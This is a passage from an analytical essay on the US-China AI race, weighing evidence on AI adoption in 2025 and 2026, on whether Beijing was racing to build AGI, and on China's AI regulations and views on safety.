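### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

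The evidence on factories has held up worst. In 2023 Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, using sources from 2019 and 2020. By 2024 China had 2,027,200 robots working in its factories and the United States had 393,700, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. China has four times the population, so it has nearly 30% more robots per person. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, from China Innovation Watch, reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index also puts China ahead on robot installations.

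Local governments help pay for this. The city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan into the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the supply chains of local carmakers, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. China has two million industrial robots, so it can clearly spread a complicated technology through its factories when manufacturers and officials both want it, although a robot that repeats the same weld all day is not AI.

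Evidence on the use of AI itself is contradictory. CSIS compares a 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, and an estimate by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. China Innovation Watch compares the official Chinese count of users with a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Date | Who measured | What they measured | China | United States |
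|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | SAS and Coleman Parkes | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| March 2025 | McKinsey | Surveyed organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| December 2025 | Chinese official count | Whole population, use in past six months | 42.8% | – |
| November 2025 | St. Louis Fed | Working-age adults using generative AI | – | 54.6% |

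The official count is 602 million Chinese users, four times the 150 million that CSIS derives from Microsoft's estimate for the previous month. The two figures for the United States also differ, but only by a factor of about two. Different definitions explain some of the discrepancy, and Microsoft may be missing people who use Chinese apps.

Both comparisons nevertheless suggest that a larger share of Americans than of Chinese use generative AI, though China has more users in total. The gap in shares may be smaller than it looks, because the Chinese percentage covers children and pensioners. It is probably also narrowing, since the official Chinese share rose by about 25 percentage points during 2025 and the American share rose by about 10.

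None of these figures quite measures diffusion in Ding's sense, which is whether firms have built AI into their work. Most of them count a student who asks a chatbot about an essay as a user. In an interview that the bank UBS published in mid-2026, Ding advised investors to discount surveys, because a company that reports "using AI" may mean almost anything. He would rather track job advertisements for machine-learning engineers, or the number of tokens that businesses pay AI models to process.

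DeepSeek's reception in China illustrates the problem. A Chinese think tank boasted that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March 2025. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, translated an investigation into these deployments by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. State bodies were buying "all-in-one machines", which are servers with a DeepSeek model already installed. Leiphone found only one leading vendor that had made any repeat sales, and those were two machines for a research institute. Enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten.

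Some small hospitals' computer systems were too outdated for the machines, and in large hospitals too many people needed to use the machines at once. Many early buyers mainly wanted to say they had adopted DeepSeek. Within four months the machines were "things of the past", according to ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*.

This is good evidence that the announcements exaggerated how far AI had spread, but weaker evidence of a lasting deficit, since customers often abandon the first version of a new product and later buy a better one. Ding also notes that the gap between trying AI and relying on it is not unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7% of American respondents used ChatGPT every day.

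Several American writers agree that adoption matters most but conclude that China is winning. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI, citing its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* gives the United States a narrow lead in the race to AGI but calls its position in four other contests "far more precarious". Eric Schmidt's commission warned in 2021 that America could lose its technological lead. He and Selina Xu now argue that AGI has distracted American firms while China concentrates on near-term applications.

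Some of this case relies on government programmes such as China's AI+ Initiative, which promotes AI across the economy but is not evidence of how widely AI is used. Spending also gives reason for caution. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half year on year in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and Ding told UBS that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models.

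Open-weight models make national comparisons even harder. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the Commission, Luong (2026) reports that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. She argues that cheap, open models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. But some of the benefit goes abroad. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service, so a Chinese invention adds to American adoption. Under Ding's theory, the country that invents a technology need not be the one that gains most from it.

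On present evidence, the United States leads in cloud software and in the share of people who use generative AI, while China leads in factory automation. The claim that China is broadly behind was reasonable in 2023 but is therefore too strong now, though the surveys do not show a general Chinese lead either. Which country benefits more will depend largely on whether AI raises productivity more in offices or on production lines, and it is too early to tell.

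Ding has not changed his mind. He told UBS that it would be "very surprising for China to emerge as the leader" and that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail". As in 2023, he cited cloud computing and the digitisation of business records, but he gave no new figures. CSIS agrees that China's cloud adoption is relatively low.

He now worries more about American policy. The United States beat Japan in computing partly because it could recruit software engineers from all over the world, and he fears that limits on international students and cuts to higher education will erode that advantage. He also thinks a serious AI accident could set adoption back for years. He suggests that some countries might have used more nuclear power if it had been regulated more prudently.

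### Would AGI make slow adoption irrelevant?

Race advocates can accept Ding's history and reply that AGI would not spread like electricity. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding describes their view as a sprint that the first country to build AGI will win within a few years, and his own as a marathon. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but AGI could do much of the equivalent work itself. It could write the connecting software, clean up the records and train the staff, or do the staff's work. A shortage of engineers would then matter far less.

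In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI that replaces workers might drive its own diffusion. Ding responds to other objections there, but not to this one.

Aschenbrenner's version of the reply barely depends on civilian adoption, since AGIs could do the AI and weapons research he describes even if small businesses never used AI. Ding had already conceded some of this, telling both the Commission and the Senate that his evidence had "less bearing" on military power, where it may be right to focus on who invents first. He added that armed forces can also be slow to spread a new system through their units.

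The reply works only if AGI arrives within years rather than decades and removes the main obstacles to adoption. AGI could make up for a lack of skill, but other obstacles involve permission or equipment. A state-owned company may refuse to let its data leave the building, however capable the software is, and a hospital may have to replace its computers before it can use AI.

The reply also assumes that the leader can turn a short head start into a permanent one. Chinese developers are now only three to eight months behind, and Lawfare points out that AI products have few of the network effects that would protect a first mover's market. If a rival built AGI half a year later, the two countries would again be competing over who used it better, unless the leader had already done something decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could.

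Weapons also have to be manufactured. If AGI designed a better drone, the country that built AGI second but had five times as many industrial robots might be the first to field that drone in large numbers. This manufacturing advantage would not help much against a cyberattack, which doesn't require mass production.

The speed of adoption so far partly supports the race advocates. Microsoft's researchers say that AI is spreading faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, so it may not take the four decades that electricity did. But they are counting people who use AI, and companies may take much longer to reorganise around it. We cannot infer from Ding's historical cases how much AGI would speed up that reorganisation, because no earlier general-purpose technology could do an engineer's job.

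## Was the Chinese government trying to build AGI first?

The race narrative starts from the claim that China is trying to build AGI first, but in 2024 its advocates offered surprisingly little evidence for this. If nobody in Beijing is trying to build AGI, it matters less to the race whether AGI could make up for slow adoption.

In this debate, "China" can mean the government, which writes the plans and controls much of the money; companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which build the models; or scientists, who judge which lines of research are promising. Any of the three could want AGI while the other two did not, yet people on both sides have used evidence about one group to draw conclusions about another.

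### The Commission's first recommendation

On 19 November 2024 the Commission sent Congress its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the ten recommendations it ranked as most important, out of 32, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to provide multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give the project a "DX" rating, which would require suppliers to fill its orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

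One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, and later became an under secretary of state.

Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and published the results in Obsolete the same day. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it, and nothing to support Helberg's statement. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely argued that commissioners who wanted a wartime mobilisation had not shown that China was racing, though he did not claim to know that it wasn't.

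The report supports his claim. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), spends about 25 pages on AI without mentioning AGI, a term that appears only in the recommendation at the front. The Commission writes that Beijing wants to lead in AI, depend less on foreign technology and "leapfrog" the United States militarily, and that America leads in models, chips and computing power. The Commission knew the critics' work, since it uses Ding's term "diffusion deficit" and cites Toner, Xiao and Ding in a footnote.

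In their chapter, the commissioners also describe a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. They identify no comparable programme for AGI.

Lovely's technical complaints are also correct. The Commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. It also writes that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text", which makes no sense. (Lovely makes a mistake too: he gives the whole report 344 endnotes, but this one chapter has more than 540.) The Commission's mistakes suggest that nobody who knew much about AI read the draft closely, but they don't show that it was wrong about Beijing.

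The Commission's definition of AGI is a more serious fault. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half describes AGI and the second is closer to superintelligence, and Lovely asked which the Commission meant. Evidence that a country was pursuing one would not show that it was pursuing the other, so it is hard to say what would confirm Helberg's statement. Luong still cited this definition in her March 2026 paper for the Commission.

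### What Beijing promised in 2017

People who say China is racing usually cite the plan its State Council published in July 2017, as Altman did in The Washington Post. Two months earlier, Google's AlphaGo program had beaten China's top player of the board game Go. The Commission notes that Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment".

The plan's best-known goal is for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the translation Lovely quotes, China's "theories, technologies, and applications should achieve world-leading levels" by that year. China would then be the world's main centre of AI innovation and have a foundation for becoming an economic power.

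A country could do all of this without building AGI, though it would need excellent laboratories, a large industry and products that many people use. It could also build AGI in one secret laboratory without achieving any of these other goals.

The State Council's economic target was also modest. It wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely converts to about $190 billion in today's money. He compares this with Statista's forecast of an $827 billion world market in 2030, including $224 billion in the United States and $155 billion in China. The target was therefore less than a quarter of the forecast world market. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double output per person in a single year, and a government that expected growth like that would presumably have aimed higher.

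The comparison is rough because people define the "AI industry" differently. The plan is also poor evidence, for either side, of what Beijing wanted in late 2024, because officials wrote it five years before ChatGPT.

According to Transformer, which draws on reporting by The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017, the year of the plan, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

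### One visitor's account, and the missile gap

Steve Hsu, an American physicist and podcast host, gave a very different account after returning in late 2024 from Shanghai and Beijing, where he had met investors, researchers and people in government. The pseudonymous writer Gwern summarised Hsu's account in a comment that Obsolete reprinted.

In Gwern's summary, Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in an AI arms race. The leadership was worried about chips, Taiwan and demographics. Researchers preferred safe, incremental work that others would cite, and nobody would risk a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit support from the very top. The people Hsu met had a "quiet confidence" that if the Americans achieved something important, China could catch up a few years later and sell it more cheaply.

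This is one visitor's impression, reported second-hand by Gwern. It deserves some weight because Hsu had been predicting for years that Chinese science would overtake the West, so he had no obvious reason to play down China's progress. But anyone working on a secret programme would be unlikely to have told him about it. His account also implies that the situation could change fast. He thought Chinese researchers were superb at following up once they had a clear target and government orders, so a decision by a few leaders might be enough to start a race.

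Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. Toner, Xiao and Ding had already compared the alarm of 2023 to the missile gap.

The missile gap shows how an alarming claim can shape policy before anyone has checked it, but it is less useful for judging China's aims. The Americans had miscounted Soviet weapons, and better intelligence could correct the count. Helberg's claim was about what China wanted, which is much harder to observe. The Soviet Union also did want long-range missiles, and by about 1970 it had more of them than the United States, so the earlier miscount did not mean the Americans were wrong about where it was heading.

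### Would the Commission have published the evidence?

One could reply to Lovely that evidence can exist without appearing in a public report. The Commission received classified briefings during the year, and it explains in its letter to Congress that it puts the key insights from them in the public report or, where appropriate, in a classified annex. Secret programmes are also designed to be hard to find. Someone searching American government publications in 1943 would have found nothing about the original Manhattan Project.

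Still, the commissioners wanted to persuade Congress, and they had heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings. If a witness had described a Chinese AGI programme, the commissioners would surely have reported it. As an illustration, suppose the report had an even chance of containing some sign of a race if Beijing was racing, and no chance if it was not. A reader who began by thinking a race as likely as not, and then found no sign of one in the report, should put the chance at one in three. A reader who expects nearly all such evidence to be classified should barely change their mind. Lovely's narrower point, that the Commission had not made its case in public, holds either way.

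Two commissioners defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios in February 2025, and neither repeated Helberg's claim. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea, said that AGI seemed to be where "everyone is headed" and that America had to be the first mover. He had told his colleagues that China's progress could surprise them at any moment. He did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about Americans being "complacent and asleep at the switch" than about a lack of regulation.

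This argument is better than Helberg's because it does not depend on knowing what Beijing wants. Kuiken had warned that something might surprise Washington, and R1 had just done so. But it apparently surprised Beijing too. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that before January 2025 neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek had achieved.

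Kuiken's rule also has no limit, because if Americans should assume the worst even when their intelligence agencies report nothing, no finding about China could ever justify holding back. The rule is a reasonable basis for small precautions, such as watching Chinese chip purchases more closely, but a much weaker one for a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### What the Chinese state has done

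The Chinese government often sets numerical targets for industries it wants to develop. Under Made in China 2025, the industrial plan it launched in 2015, Chinese firms were to supply 80% of the domestic market for electric vehicles and batteries, 70% for industrial robots and 40% for mobile-phone chips.

Beijing has announced no such target for AGI. Premier Li Qiang launched the AI+ Initiative in 2024, and Transformer calls it the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. It contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to get industries using AI, much as the 2015 Internet+ plan tried to get them online. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with China's demographic problems.

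In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, Beijing said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That wording doesn't commit anyone to a budget or a deadline. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the planners may have meant something as ordinary as a model that handles many kinds of task. Still, the inclusion of general AI in the country's main planning document shows that Beijing has some interest in it.

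These documents are good evidence that Beijing does not treat AGI as an industrial goal, the way it treats electric cars, but they tell us little about any secret military programme, because governments do not publish production targets for those. The Chinese military's public purchases of AI look fairly mundane. The Commission cites a study of almost 2,000 contracts that the People's Liberation Army awarded between April and November 2020. Only 119 appeared to be directly about AI, and the largest groups were for autonomous vehicles (38%) and for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (17%). But the researchers saw only unclassified contracts, all from before ChatGPT.

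The resources used by a secret AGI programme would be harder to hide. If the programme followed the American method, it would need a huge number of advanced chips working together, and export controls have made those chips scarce in China. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power.

Beijing is pooling computing power, but largely to share it out. The Commission describes a state project to build data centres in China's western provinces and link them to existing ones in a national network. By June 2024 the government had put about $6.2 billion into the project, and companies and other investors had put in more than $28.4 billion. At least 16 local governments had offered companies coupons for cheap time at state-run data centres.

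About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024. A month later, Baidu's chief executive complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power. A government rushing to build one extremely capable system would probably have closed many of those projects and taken their chips.

The state has spent far more on making chips. The Economist Intelligence Unit estimated in March 2024 that state-led investment in the semiconductor industry had exceeded $150 billion over ten years. This fits Hsu's impression of what worried the leadership. But a government that wanted AGI eventually might also start with chips, so the spending is stronger evidence against a rush to build AGI than against a long-term ambition.

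Some of Beijing's restraint may come from having too few chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, with fewer advanced chips and less capital, to bet everything on scaling up. Supporters of export controls could fairly claim that restraint as a success and add that Beijing might start racing if Washington sold it more chips.

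Beijing's response to an offer of better chips is therefore the most telling evidence. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, which suggest Nvidia had sold none there by spring 2026. A government that expected AGI within a year or two, and thought everything depended on getting it first, would have bought every chip it could. Beijing apparently cared more about building up its own chip industry, even if that meant slowing its labs.

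The lack of secrecy is also hard to reconcile with a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that neither country yet shows the level of secrecy and technology control seen in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the government has promoted this openness at home and abroad. If Beijing thought the first AGI would decide the balance of power, it would have good reason to stop these releases.

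### What Chinese companies and scientists want

The heads of several Chinese companies, however, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said openly that they want to build AGI. The usual reply is that the companies have too little money. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising, including its stock-market flotation, at about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also has customers to serve. According to Graylin, it earns more than 60% of its revenue by installing its systems on other businesses' premises. But small budgets have not kept these companies from competing, since the best Chinese models are only three to eight months behind the best American ones.

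In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the race to AGI as "being run between U.S. companies". That goes too far, because they judge the two countries by different standards. The American government had no AGI project in late 2024 either, which is why the Commission asked for one. Neither country was racing if that requires a government project, and both were if it only requires companies that say they want AGI and keep building better models, although the American companies were spending far more.

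The difference between company and state would matter less if Beijing could take the companies over. Graylin stresses that Chinese labs spend most of their energy competing with one another, but accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. The state has already pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. The founders' ambitions are therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing has decided to race, but they suggest that it could start quickly, with capable teams that already want to do the work.

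China's scientists disagree about what AGI is and how to build it. Zhu Songchun runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence but doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's top prize, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

The state funds some research on more general methods. In testimony to the Commission, Luong (2024) cited two programmes that China's national science foundation announced in 2023, one on "explainable and generalizable" AI and one on generative AI. Such grants show scientific interest, but they are ordinary science policy, far from a Manhattan Project.

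If Zhu and Yao are right, however, counting chips could miss part of a Chinese effort, because their route to AGI would go through robots. In October 2023 China's industry ministry said the country would have a world-class system for developing humanoid robots by 2025. The ministry wanted the robots for manufacturing and similar work, so Beijing could get closer to AGI by this route without having made it a goal.

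### Did Beijing believe in AGI?

By 2025 much of the argument was about whether China's leaders thought AGI was near. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that most of the influential policy advisers did not think so. These advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were also unsure whether the top leaders wanted AGI at all, as Americans usually use the term.

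Chinese officials tend to write about AI as a tool for the economy, which is a different concern from building AGI first. In the People's Daily, the state planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

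In October 2025 NBC News ran a story whose headline began "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Rendall and colleagues, writing a year later, cite the story as a contrary view. They conclude that China is not "obviously talking or behaving" as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public".

The Commission may also have shifted its attention, though the evidence is thin. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, but the list follows the order of the report's chapters, so being listed first is less significant than it was in 2024. Luong's 2026 paper is more suggestive of a shift because it warns that limits on training chips may not stop China from gaining an advantage through its factories, a concern closer to Ding's subject than to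 Helberg's.

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest version of the critique in a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

This is accurate about who has told the story. Altman, Aschenbrenner and the Commission all told some version of it, and none of them pointed to a Chinese programme that others could check. But a story's origins cannot show that it is false. Beijing's actions are a better reason to doubt it, especially its willingness to turn away advanced chips. Based on that evidence, the Chinese government was probably not racing to AGI in 2024, and it has given no clear public sign of doing so since. However, "fiction" is too strong a word for the AGI ambitions of DeepSeek's or Zhipu's founders.

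Rendall and colleagues also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter when arguing that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If that is why Chinese leaders have held back, one convincing demonstration could change their minds, and outsiders might not find out for some time.

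## Did China's own AI rules weaken the case against regulation?

Many Americans who invoked the race with China were opposing safety rules rather than calling for an AGI project. They argued that rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and so give China the lead. Altman and Schmidt had made similar arguments by 2023, as did opponents of SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024. Politicians and lobbyists kept making the argument after DeepSeek released R1. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Lobbyists used the same argument to defend a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed but which never became law.

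Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), he identifies three assumptions behind it: that a lead won through speed will last, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that the extra speed makes a country safer than oversight would. The claim that China would take the lead also depends on Chinese developers facing less burdensome rules.

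Toner, Xiao and Ding had disputed that last assumption in June 2023, writing that Chinese developers worked under stricter rules than Americans did. A month later, Matt Sheehan set out the rules in detail in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). He complained that foreigners either dismissed them, arguing that Xi Jinping could ignore any rule he liked, or used them as a political prop. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival write the rules for AI. He was citing China as a reason to regulate quickly, though some other Americans cited it as a reason not to regulate.

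### What Chinese companies had to do

By August 2023, China had three national regulations on AI, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), its internet regulator, had led work on all three. The oldest covers algorithms that recommend news, videos and products. The Party began worrying about these algorithms in 2017 because ByteDance's news apps let software choose what people read. The regulation, in force since March 2022, requires platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand. It also limits price discrimination, protects delivery workers scheduled by algorithms, and lets users turn off recommendations.

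This regulation created the algorithm registry, which later regulations reused. Any developer whose algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilise people has to tell the government how it trained and deployed the algorithm, including which datasets it used. The developer must also complete a security self-assessment. The public can see a shortened version of each successful filing.

The regulation on "deep synthesis" covers text, images, audio and video made with AI. (Tencent promoted the term as a less alarming name for deepfakes.) Providers have to label material that might mislead people, check users' real names and file with the registry. Regulators finalised it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

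In April 2023 the CAC published another set of draft rules, this time for generative AI. They required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard Sheehan thought chatbots might be unable to meet. The final version, which the CAC wrote with six other government bodies, was much milder and took effect on 15 August. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang compares the draft and final versions in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024).

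| Issue | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output is true and accurate | Providers must take appropriate steps |
| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | No deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Providers must suspend or end their service | Providers may warn them or limit features instead |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |

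The final measures still gave the CAC a good deal of power. Before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, a company had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Lawyers found this assessment slower and more demanding than earlier ones for online services. A draft standard from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set detailed criteria for the training data and the model. Regulators had already told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT and made Apple remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

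Zhang calls the assessment a licensing requirement and says no other country had one. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but developers did not need permission to release a chatbot. The critics were right that, on this point, China regulated AI more heavily than the United States did.

### Rules about speech, gently enforced

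However, most of these rules governed what people could read. Sheehan names information control as a central goal of all three regulations. The CAC grew out of an office in the Party's propaganda department, and the generative AI draft included a requirement that companies "uphold core socialist values". Zhang finds that the security assessments concentrated on content and neglected other kinds of safety. Checks for criticism of the Party do not show whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen.

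The final measures also exempted research, internal use and business services not offered to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore have trained the most capable system in the world, and used it for AI research, without seeking the CAC's permission. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to come from this kind of internal work, so the 2023 measures are almost no evidence that Beijing was cautious about AGI.

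China's rules are better evidence against the idea that China is an unregulated rival. Testing takes a company time whatever its purpose, and engineers who spend a month training a chatbot to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square cannot spend that month making it more capable. Someone who thinks regulation makes a country lose the race should expect China's rules to have slowed China down.

Zhang argues, in effect, that China's rules hardly weakened the case against regulation. The CAC approved the first 11 companies on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect, and had approved more than 40 models and applications by January 2024. Lawyers told her that since late 2023 many companies had only needed to register their assessments with a local CAC office instead of waiting for a licence. Baidu's founder counted 238 large models in China in January 2024, so most had no approval.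 Zhang sees this as a sign of how much AI work escaped oversight, rather than of a very strict regulator.

She gives several reasons for the leniency. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to hold them back. The economic slump in 2023 and American chip controls made officials even more eager to help the industry. The courts also helped AI companies. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with AI could have copyright protection, and the judge said this would encourage people to use the technology.

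Zhang concludes that lax regulation could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. This is the most useful evidence that opponents of American regulation have, though she is not on their side. But the American burdens she describes are mainly private lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination, which dropping a safety rule would not prevent. She also considers China's leniency dangerous, because fierce competition was already leading companies there to neglect safety.

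The leniency may not last, either. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong it thinks its technology and economy are. Zhang was describing a period of weakness. If the pattern holds, Chinese companies could face stricter rules as they catch up.

### What the Party meant by safety

In July 2024 the Party's leaders went beyond regulating content and called for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". They did so at the Third Plenum, a meeting held every five years to set economic and social policy. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials had used it for issues from hacking to censorship. When leaders said earlier that AI should be safe and controllable, they mostly meant that China should control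 its own technology.

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan infers the phrase's likely meaning from where it appears. It comes in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety, disaster relief and the control of biological risks. The Party dealt with AI-generated content in a different part of the document. He concludes that the leaders had in mind large-scale dangers to the public, comparable to epidemics or industrial disasters.

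The inference is good, but a single clause is limited evidence for it. The Party's official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers. An article in the People's Daily came closer, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan admits that it was still unclear which risks the Party meant or what it planned to do about them.

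The concern had started among scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, then the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on AGI that could improve itself until it far surpassed people. He and his co-authors wrote that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In October 2023 Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in asking big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Sheehan thinks such scientists matter more in Beijing than their counterparts do in Washington, because the Chinese government consults academics, while company executives tend to dominate American debates.

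That month, Xi himself called for AI to remain "under human control". A few weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Sheehan treats this evidence cautiously, because the declaration required nothing of its signatories and Beijing also wanted to keep its place in international discussions.

In its May 2024 report *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, or about 90 in all. Eleven research groups had written a substantial share of them. Some papers were about misuse in biology and chemistry or making models forget dangerous knowledge, and others tested models for signs of seeking power.

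AI safety research in China was a real field, but it was small and mostly in universities. Party leaders had become interested in safety before that interest had much effect on Chinese AI products. Sheehan notes that leading Chinese AI companies, unlike American ones, published relatively little safety work. Zhang, citing an earlier Concordia AI study, writes that some leading Chinese models as capable as GPT-3.5 had not been rigorously tested for dangerous abilities.

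Sheehan also did not think it had displaced competition. He wrote that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and quoted a phrase Chinese policy advisers often use: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

### Was China more likely to have an accident?

Three days before publishing Toner, Xiao and Ding's essay, Foreign Affairs ran a much gloomier one by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their essay, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), begins with Chernobyl. The worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened while most people were worrying about the arms race. It was an accident at an obscure power station, and the authorities' bungling made it worse.

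In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, the two told Joe Webster of The China-Russia Report that they thought AI accidents were most likely in China. They said China had a loose safety culture, a long record of mismanaging crises, and a government that made people forget disasters so that nobody learned from them. The authorities had harassed or detained people who raised the alarm about SARS, Covid and HIV-contaminated blood. Kelley added that about four in five Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with 35% of Americans. She wondered whether China's support for international standards was "all for show".

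Nearly all these examples come from medicine and public health, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since the same censors and local officials would probably deal with an AI accident. But Kelley also said that few people in China were speaking out about the dangers of AI, which looked less true a year later, when Yao and other prominent scientists were doing so publicly. Even so, warning about future AI is much safer than accusing one's own employer or ministry of hiding an accident.

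Drexel and Kelley's argument doesn't support deregulation in America. An American lead of a few months would not stop a careless Chinese lab from having an accident a few months later. They wanted Washington to monitor Chinese labs, limit their access to chips and build "responsible safety frameworks" with its allies. Zhang cites their warning and shares their worry about accidents, but objects that chip controls push China towards self-sufficiency and leave Americans knowing less about what Chinese labs are doing.

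### Chinese AI law in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Sheehan expected China to follow its separate AI regulations with a single national law, but it still had none by the autumn of 2026. That October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* was still reporting on drafts by experts. One draft, updated in 2025, added protection for whistleblowers, which would address one of Drexel and Kelley's complaints if it became law.

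China made only modest changes to its binding AI rules. On 28 October 2025 it revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since 2017 and added an article on AI. According to AI Safety in China, the article promises support for research and closer monitoring of risks but places no new legal requirements on companies.

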